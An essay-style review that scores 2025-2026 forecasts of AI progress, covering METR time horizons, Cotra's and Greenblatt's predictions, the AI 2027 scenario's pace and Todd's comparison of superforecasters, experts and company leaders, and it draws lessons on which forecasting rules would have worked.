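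| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra adjusted her forecast too little for the faster slope. She says she took that slope quite seriously, but she raised her median by only four hours, even though the slope implied a figure more than twice her starting point. Even her 80th percentile was below both of the faster projections, so in effect she gave less than a 20% chance that growth would continue at the pace of the past two years.

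She had some reason to be careful, because when she scored her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark. Her big underestimate was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she had expected.

Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of around 12 hours in February made the 24-hour median forecast hard to defend. From there, even the slow trend, which doubles every seven months, gives about 35 hours by the end of December, and the 2025 trend gives about 100. Cotra put less weight on the 12-hour estimate than on the model's results on METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of those every time. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

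She also began to doubt that the time horizon meant much at that length. A month-long software project breaks down into pieces fairly well, and a year-long one nearly always does, whereas ten people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep working on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole. But if it works even partly, the horizon could rise very suddenly, and past growth rates would be a poor guide.

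In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten other forecasts she had made in January. Half were for tasks she had thought AI was 80% likely to do by the end of the year, and half were for harder versions she had put at 20%. Several AIs had already got perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude had finished two Pokémon games. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that any had organised a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

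### Grading AI 2027 by its speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo measure how fast the world is moving through their AI 2027 scenario, whereas most forecasters mark a prediction as right or wrong. A pace of 1x means events are on schedule, and 0.5x means they are taking twice as long.

For example, the scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so progress on this measure was about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at around $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well short of the predicted 85%.

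Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04x the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model, but 0.66x the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

In February 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at roughly 65%, after averaging within categories and then across them. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. By August they had raised the estimate to 70% to 90%, partly because of new data. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which SWE-bench had done badly, so some of the apparent improvement comes from a change in what they counted.

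The grade may be too harsh in one respect. After METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the scenario. It explains that its estimate for late 2025 ended up about where it had previously put early 2025. The scorecard therefore showed little progress, even though AI had become more useful over the year.

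A pace turns into a date by simple division. AI 2027 has AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication:

$$\text{months after April 2025} = \frac{21}{\text{pace}}$$

At 65% that is 32 months, or December 2027. At 75% it is August 2027, and at 90%, March 2027. In August, Kokotajlo used a calculation like this to move his forecast a month earlier. But in February, he and Lifland had expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved the 65% date to mid-2028.

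The method is good discipline because it commits the authors to detailed predictions. But so far they have graded only the early part of the story, in which AI improves steadily and companies make more money. It is too early to grade the later part, which describes runaway progress in AI research. Their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The next section predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects under the state, which the authors concede has not happened.

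### Greenblatt's 6%

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt tried to make this prediction testable. He takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do all or nearly all AI research without people, nearly all the remote work in scientific research at a typical company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. In the autumn of 2025, he gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

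Greenblatt's main argument was that the trends were too slow. METR's long-run trend implied horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. The same slope had misled Cotra, and models reached three hours at 80% in April, eight months early. But Greenblatt's conclusion didn't depend on the exact slope, because an AI with a three-hour horizon is still a very long way from doing everyone's desk job.

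He also sketched what would have to happen along the way if Anthropic was right, by compressing the AI 2027 timeline to 60% of its length. The sketch includes dated checkpoints for how much AI speeds up research engineers, which readers can compare with later estimates.

| Checkpoint | Speed-up needed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | 1.6x (Greenblatt, for OpenAI and Anthropic) |
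| June 2026 | almost 3x | about 2.5x (Kwa, for Anthropic) |
| September 2026 | about 5x | about 2.9x (implied by METR's assessment in October) |
| December 2026 | all research engineering automated | people still direct the work |

The comparison is loose because the second and third estimates cover all of a researcher's work, and the speed-up for engineering alone is probably larger. Still, AI progress stayed surprisingly close to Anthropic's timeline until the summer and then seems to have fallen behind. Agents at OpenAI were failing at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks in October, so the December checkpoint looks like a clear miss. Powerful AI by early 2027 would now require a very sudden jump in progress.

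Even so, Greenblatt has moved toward shorter timelines. In April 2026, writing for Redwood Research, he raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. He described his numbers as pretty unstable.

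He did not go higher partly because faster engineering had not yet sped up overall AI progress much. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that a 1.6x speed-up in engineering was speeding up overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x. Half a year later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that the overall speed-up at Anthropic was 1.7x. If both figures are right, the extra speed from AI roughly quadrupled in that time. More likely, some of the difference arises because different people made the estimates.

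### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

The widest comparison of forecasters is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

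Several of the questions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute runs in waves. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
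| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the first two, so the typical forecast was even worse. His guess of six hours for the time horizon was good. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

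Not every group underestimated progress, though. Epoch AI reports on a survey in which people forecast, around the end of 2024, how AI would score on several benchmarks a year later. The median forecast was close for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual score of 40.7%), too low for OSWorld (60% against 72.6%) and Cybench, a computer-security test (62% against 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). By contrast, Todd predicted in August 2025 that the FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, which is lower than the survey's accurate forecast for a year earlier.

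"Almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of the forecasts Todd looked at, but not a general rule about forecasters. His scoring also covers only one period, when progress sped up, so anyone who leaned toward fast progress looks good, whether or not they had good reasons.

For the bigger milestones, the groups are still decades apart, and much of that comes from the questions.

| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
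|---|---|---|
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same academics | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 (median) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | One system passes a long conversation test, a coding test and a broad exam, and assembles a model car | about 2030 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI does AI research with no human help | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
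| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Firing all technical staff slows the leading company by less than 25% | 10% by the end of 2026 |

Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus figure has fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. They also found that rewording the same definition can shift a survey's median by ten to 15 years. Clark's forecast comes from X-Risk Daily (2026), which cites Axios. The survey medians are the oldest numbers here, and they come from a profession whose forecasts on mathematics were off by 28 years when its members were surveyed again in late 2024. A sceptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites another survey, in which the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Given superforecasters' record on the short-term questions, that date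 deserves less weight than their reputation would suggest.

### Which rules would have worked

Cotra and Todd made nearly the same mistake. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast growth halfway between the two trends. This was a sensible hedge, but the growth he forecast was too slow. Averaging would have helped Cotra somewhat. The geometric mean of her three January projections is 33 hours, which is better than 24 hours but still below what the slow trend projected once Opus 4.6 was out.

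The best way to forecast 2026 would have been to extend the 2025 trend. Time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2025, and in November 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Cotra had already come to this view in March.

Newer data isn't always better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from the jump between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, at about one doubling a month. At that rate, by the end of 2026 AI would be doing tasks that take a person more than five years, and by mid-2027 tasks that take 300 years. The author warned against putting much confidence in this projection, and METR's measurements since then don't come close to it. A year of data, covering half a dozen leading models, seems to be enough to detect a real change of pace without overreacting to one lucky result.

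This rule has had only one proper test, and it will fail whenever growth slows. Forecasters who believe that AI companies will soon be unable to keep scaling up training have a reason to prefer the long-run slope. The possibility that growth might revert to the mean is a weak reason unless they can explain why it would.

Todd's second mistake, which is easy to avoid, was to think in percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who make this mistake will expect the same progress to raise a score from 10% to only 12%, and will be surprised when a benchmark that hardly moved for a year is suddenly half solved.

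Deferring to company leaders would have beaten deferring to superforecasters. Amodei's forecast of 90% fits Todd's rule quite well, since Anthropic had passed 80% by the fourteenth month. But the rule allows the wait to be up to three times as long as predicted, which adds more time to distant forecasts. Anthropic predicted powerful AI about 22 months ahead, so the rule gives a date between early 2027 and autumn 2030.

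The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the more serious objection that some leaders' predicted dates never get any closer. Amodei said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and he gave the same estimate 20 months later. Elon Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. Insiders also disagree with each other and with the outsiders who know them best. Clark and Greenblatt forecast much the same event within weeks of each other, and one gave it more than twice the probability the other did.

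The remaining option is to widen the range. Cotra's middle 60% ran from 15 to 40 hours, a factor of less than three, when two reasonable choices of slope gave forecasts that differed by a factor of more than three. A range should at least cover what each plausible slope implies. Hers would then have run from about 16 to 68 hours, before allowing for any new change of pace. Widening the range this way loses little information in a one-year forecast, but over five years the same two slopes lead to such different results that the range hardly rules anything out, and a forecaster has to decide which slope to believe.

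### Why benchmark forecasts say little about transformation

Suppose that in 2024 someone thought three scenarios equally likely: benchmark scores rise slowly and the world doesn't change much, scores rise fast but the world still doesn't change much for decades, or scores rise fast and AI transforms the world by 2035. Two years of fast-rising scores rule out the first scenario, so the chance of transformation by 2035 goes from a third to a half. Another record on FrontierMath wouldn't raise it further, because it would fit both remaining scenarios equally well.

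Many sceptics held the first view, and they should change their minds. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argued partly from how slow and incremental progress seemed between GPT-3.5 and o3-mini. That argument now looks weak, but for now someone could still hold the title's prediction for the second view's reasons.

The forecasters who were so wrong about mathematics have been roughly right about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry were correct that AI would improve very quickly, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. It would be a mistake to assume that forecasts of economic growth are as far off as the FrontierMath forecasts were.

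Revenue is better evidence than a benchmark, and forecasters underestimated revenue too. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of American output, and customers can spend that much on AI that is only a very good programming tool. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts the jump in revenue among the year's main pieces of evidence, along with AI's continued struggle to run a business.

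In August, Cotra similarly didn't think she should automatically raise her odds on the extreme outcomes just because AI had reached her milestones early. She had picked those tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her 10% estimate for automated AI research had seemed a bit high to other forecasters in January, but by March it seemed about right to her again. She expected automating AI research to take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.
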